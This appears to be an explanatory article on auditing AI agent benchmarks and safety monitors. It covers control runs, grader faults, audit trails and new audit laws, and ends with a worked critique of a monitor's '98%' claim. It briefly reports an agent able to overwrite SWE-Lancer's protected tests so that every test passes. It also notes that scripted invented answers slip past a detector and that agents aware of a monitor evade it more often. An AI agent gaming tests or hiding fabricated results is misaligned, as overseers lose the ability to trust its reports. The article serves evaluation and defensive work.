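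Safety graders need a control of this kind too. R-Judge is a benchmark that asks a model whether recorded agent runs are unsafe, and 52.7% of its 571 records are. It reports F1, which combines precision and sensitivity. A program that answers "unsafe" every time catches every unsafe run, has a precision of 52.7%, and gets an F1 of 0.690. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that this score beats five of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell safe from unsafe to some degree. OpenAI's o3-mini, which correctly cleared 97% of the safe runs, scored only 0.702. Averaging the accuracy on safe and unsafe runs would have given the always-"unsafe" program 0.5, the same as guessing.

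### A fault that changed the ranking

A do-nothing run can also expose a fault in the software around a benchmark. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, audited 4,320 runs by four agents on τ-bench's retail tasks. The benchmark's grader finds the correct final state of the database by resetting it and carrying out the reference solution, but it doesn't restore the agent's version afterward. This is harmless in the benchmark's own software, which doesn't read the database again. Chen's software, however, scored each run separately after the session had ended, when the database already held the reference solution's result, so it compared that result with itself. An agent that said goodbye without changing anything therefore passed the database check.

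Chen had kept the logs, so Chen could replay every recorded action on a clean database. Overall success fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The drop ranged from 24 to 34 points across agents, which was enough to change their ranking. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from first place, where chance could explain its lead, to third, 8.8 points behind Qwen3.7-Plus. Subtracting the average error from every agent's score would not have corrected the ranking.

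Chen attributes the false passes to the way his own software used the grader, and doesn't claim that other people's τ-bench scores are inflated this way. But anyone who connects a benchmark to their own tools could make the same mistake, so an evaluator should ask for control results from the set-up that produced the published score.

### Correct solutions and planted errors

Some newer benchmarks publish the results of their control runs. In *Anchor* (2026), which tests agents on business software, the reference solution got full marks on all 300 tasks and a run that did nothing got zero on all 300. *CFAgentBench* (2026), on construction finance, reports the same for its 40 executable tasks. *BIABench* (2026), which covers the analysis of microscope images, runs the correct answers through its grader and reports a score of about 1.0.

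An evaluator should ask whether each task's correct solution is periodically rerun through the grader. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld had broken because websites changed after the benchmark's release. The resulting failures looked like a weakness in the agents, and one leading agent's score on those tasks was 28 points too low.

Planted errors are the most informative control and the hardest to design. Chen planted seven kinds of fault in graders, in several versions, and tested which of eight checks would detect them. The checks caught 54 of the 57 faulty graders that behaved measurably differently from a sound one. The three misses were the same fault in three settings. The grader suppressed its own crash, and the check for crashes then recorded that it didn't apply. Chen invented all the faults, so the 54 out of 57 result can't be used to estimate how many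 unknown faults the checks would find.

Sediqin and colleagues ran a similar test on their detector for unearned answers, which looks for results that no calculation in the log produced. They took runs that the detector had cleared and inserted the correct answer by hand, and the detector flagged 36 of 38. When they had a script write the answer instead, it flagged 2 of 45. An agent that invents a figure and prints it from a short program would therefore nearly always go undetected, and reporting only the first result would hide this.

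It also helps to test the benchmark with an agent that tries to cheat, which can expose flaws that an idle agent would not. The programming benchmark SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could overwrite the files inside without the password. The agent could replace each test with one that always passes and score 100% without solving anything.

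### Evidence published with the score

An evaluator can test the grader by running controls, but judging a published score also requires records of how the benchmark was built and how the runs were conducted. Researchers have proposed several standards for these records.

The most sweeping proposal is "no leaderboard without an audit trail", a rule from *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), an article accepted by *Communications of the ACM*. The trail would report how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details its tests require, what the developers did about leaked answers, and how much uncertainty remains. The developer would also give a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. Ganhotra criticizes OpenAI for not publishing its verdict on each task when it audited SWE-bench Pro, because nobody else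 can rescore a model with the broken tasks excluded.

He wants the same rule for companies' private benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on a test called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", but disclosed nothing about what the test contained or how it was vetted, so outsiders can't check the score.

Ganhotra's trail mostly describes the benchmark. To check a disputed run rather than a summary of it, an evaluator needs records of the run itself. Shao and colleagues recommend keeping the task's rules, everything the agent did, the work it submitted, and the grader's output. The records should list commands with the files or web addresses they touched and a pointer to the raw log. Each submitted file should have a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits them.

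A report can also show how much of a score its records support. Chen describes a method by Gao and Zhou that sorts runs by whether the evidence supports success, contradicts it, or is missing. If 60 of 100 runs have good evidence of success and 15 have too little evidence to tell, the score is 60% to 75%. This range is more useful than a single figure because it rewards good record-keeping, since a developer can narrow it just by saving more logs.

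Sediqin and colleagues go furthest, with a "trust layer" that leaves the original score unchanged and reports the results of four checks beside it. On Terminal-Bench, which grades work done through text commands, 76 of 180 recorded passes (42%) cleared all four checks, compared with 19 of 84 (23%) on the professional tasks they studied first. About 87% of the rejected Terminal-Bench passes failed a check that used no AI judgment.

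The 42% is not an estimate of how many passes were correct, because the most common reason for rejection was that the agent didn't get the same result in all five attempts. This happened with 68 of the 180 passes. Such inconsistency matters a great deal to someone who wants to run an agent unattended every night, but these passes still show that the agent can do the task at least sometimes. The stability check's own results also vary between rounds. One agent's results varied on 25% of tasks in one round of repeats and on 46% of a subset of those tasks in another.

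### Cost, secrecy and the checker's own interests

Keeping records costs much less than creating them again. Chen could correct 4,320 runs without calling a model because the logs had been kept. Repeating every task five times costs about five times as much as running it once, and expert reviewers cost even more. A team choosing a tool for a two-week trial can reasonably stop after the first six questions, but a hospital that will let an agent alter patients' records should pay for the sample.

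Handing the work to an AI judge may not help much. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* cites a study of 9,876 runs in which AI judges tried to spot the failures. Given one failed run and one successful one, the best judge would have picked out the failure about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Companies have some good reasons not to publish logs, which can contain customers' data, working attacks or research that competitors would like to see. But none of these reasons justifies refusing access to an outside reviewer who signs a confidentiality agreement. Under such an agreement, the public has to trust the reviewer and may learn little, as happened with METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic.

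Publishing test items creates a different problem, because the next model may memorise them. This is the best objection to a strict version of Ganhotra's rule. Developers can partly address it by keeping some tasks secret, as *CFAgentBench* does with 303 tasks alongside 569 public ones, and by giving the secret tasks to an auditor. They can publish retired tasks in full.

The checker may also have something to gain. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a motive to be gentle, and a company that sells a rival benchmark has a motive to find faults. OpenZeppelin had something to gain from criticising EVMbench, but it gave reasons that readers could check against the code. An evaluator should give much less weight to an interested party's verdict when it lacks such evidence.

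### What the law requires

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the largest AI developers to undergo outside audits. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois was the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on these companies, after California and New York, and went further than either by requiring a yearly independent audit. The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. According to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor, the auditor must get all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, though the company may impose confidentiality rules.

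The auditor reports on whether the company substantially complied with the law's requirements for its safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages serious risks. A company could pass the audit while publishing a refusal rate based on a keyword rule. The auditor would probably check that rate only if the company had promised in its framework to measure refusals in a particular way.

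California's AB 1405 regulates AI auditors through a public registry that must open by 1 January 2029, according to the state's official digest on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) page. From that date, nobody may sell the audits the law covers without registering. Auditors must turn down work if a financial or personal interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. An earlier version would have barred them from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final digest mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting one during the audit. The digest does not mention any duty to test whether a reported metric is accurate, or any duty on developers to commission an audit.

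On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An external auditor could examine published figures, but none of the reported commitments requires a company to have them checked, and the accord is not legally enforceable.

A customer who needs a reliable count is better off with a contract that lets them check it by drawing a random sample from the logs.

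### "Our monitor stopped 98% of harmful actions"

Suppose a company sells a monitor that watches AI agents and blocks dangerous actions, such as deleting a customer's database. The company says the monitor stopped 98% of harmful actions. When asked, it explains that this means 490 out of 500.

| Question | An answer that raises confidence | An answer that lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| What made an action "harmful"? | An outside team's definition, fixed before the test | The monitor flagged it |
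| What does "stopped" mean? | The action never took effect | The monitor sent an alert |
| What did you leave out? | Nothing, and timeouts count as misses | 50 harmful actions during which the monitor timed out |
| Are these 500 different actions? | Yes | One agent retried a blocked command 400 times |
| How often does it block harmless actions? | 0.1% of the time, in the same test | Nobody measured that |
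| Who chose the harmful actions? | People who had not seen the monitor's rules | The team that wrote the rules |
| May we sample the logs? | Yes, including actions the monitor allowed | Here are some screenshots |
| What would have lowered the figure? | Agents that knew about the monitor, which it stopped 91% of the time | Nothing |

If "harmful" means whatever the monitor flagged, the 500 actions exclude every harmful action the monitor missed, and the 98% shows only that it usually blocks an action once it has flagged it.

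Different answers would change the number. Counting the 50 timeouts as misses gives 490 out of 550, or 89%. If 400 of the 490 blocked actions were retries of one command, the monitor stopped 91 of 101 different actions, or 90%. An independent total could also lower the figure. If the customer's staff restored data from backups after 30 separate harmful actions in the same period, but the company counted only ten misses, there were at least 520 harmful actions and the monitor stopped at most 94% of them.

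The false alarm rate matters because a monitor that blocks everything would stop 100% of harmful actions. If the customer's agents take a million harmless actions a day and the monitor blocks 1% of them, it interrupts work 10,000 times a day, and somebody will probably switch it off.

As a do-nothing control, the company should repeat the test with the monitor turned off. If 300 of the 500 actions still fail, perhaps because the agents lack the right passwords, the monitor wasn't needed to stop them. The other 200 would have done damage. In the worst case, all ten misses were among those 200, and the monitor prevented the remaining 190, or 95%.

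If the favorable answers are confirmed, the company can defend a narrower claim. It can say that the monitor blocked 490 of 500 different harmful actions chosen by outsiders and 0.1% of harmless ones, and that it did worse against agents that knew it was there.
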